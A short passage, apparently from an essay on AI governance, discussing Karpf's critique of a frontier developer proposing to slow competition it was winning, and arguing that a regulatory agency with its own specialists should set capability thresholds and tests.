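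In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects more to who made the proposals than to what they contain. He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. His objection is a good reason for an agency, rather than a developer, to choose the thresholds and the tests. The agency would need its own specialists to do that well, but the few people qualified are already in demand to review models.
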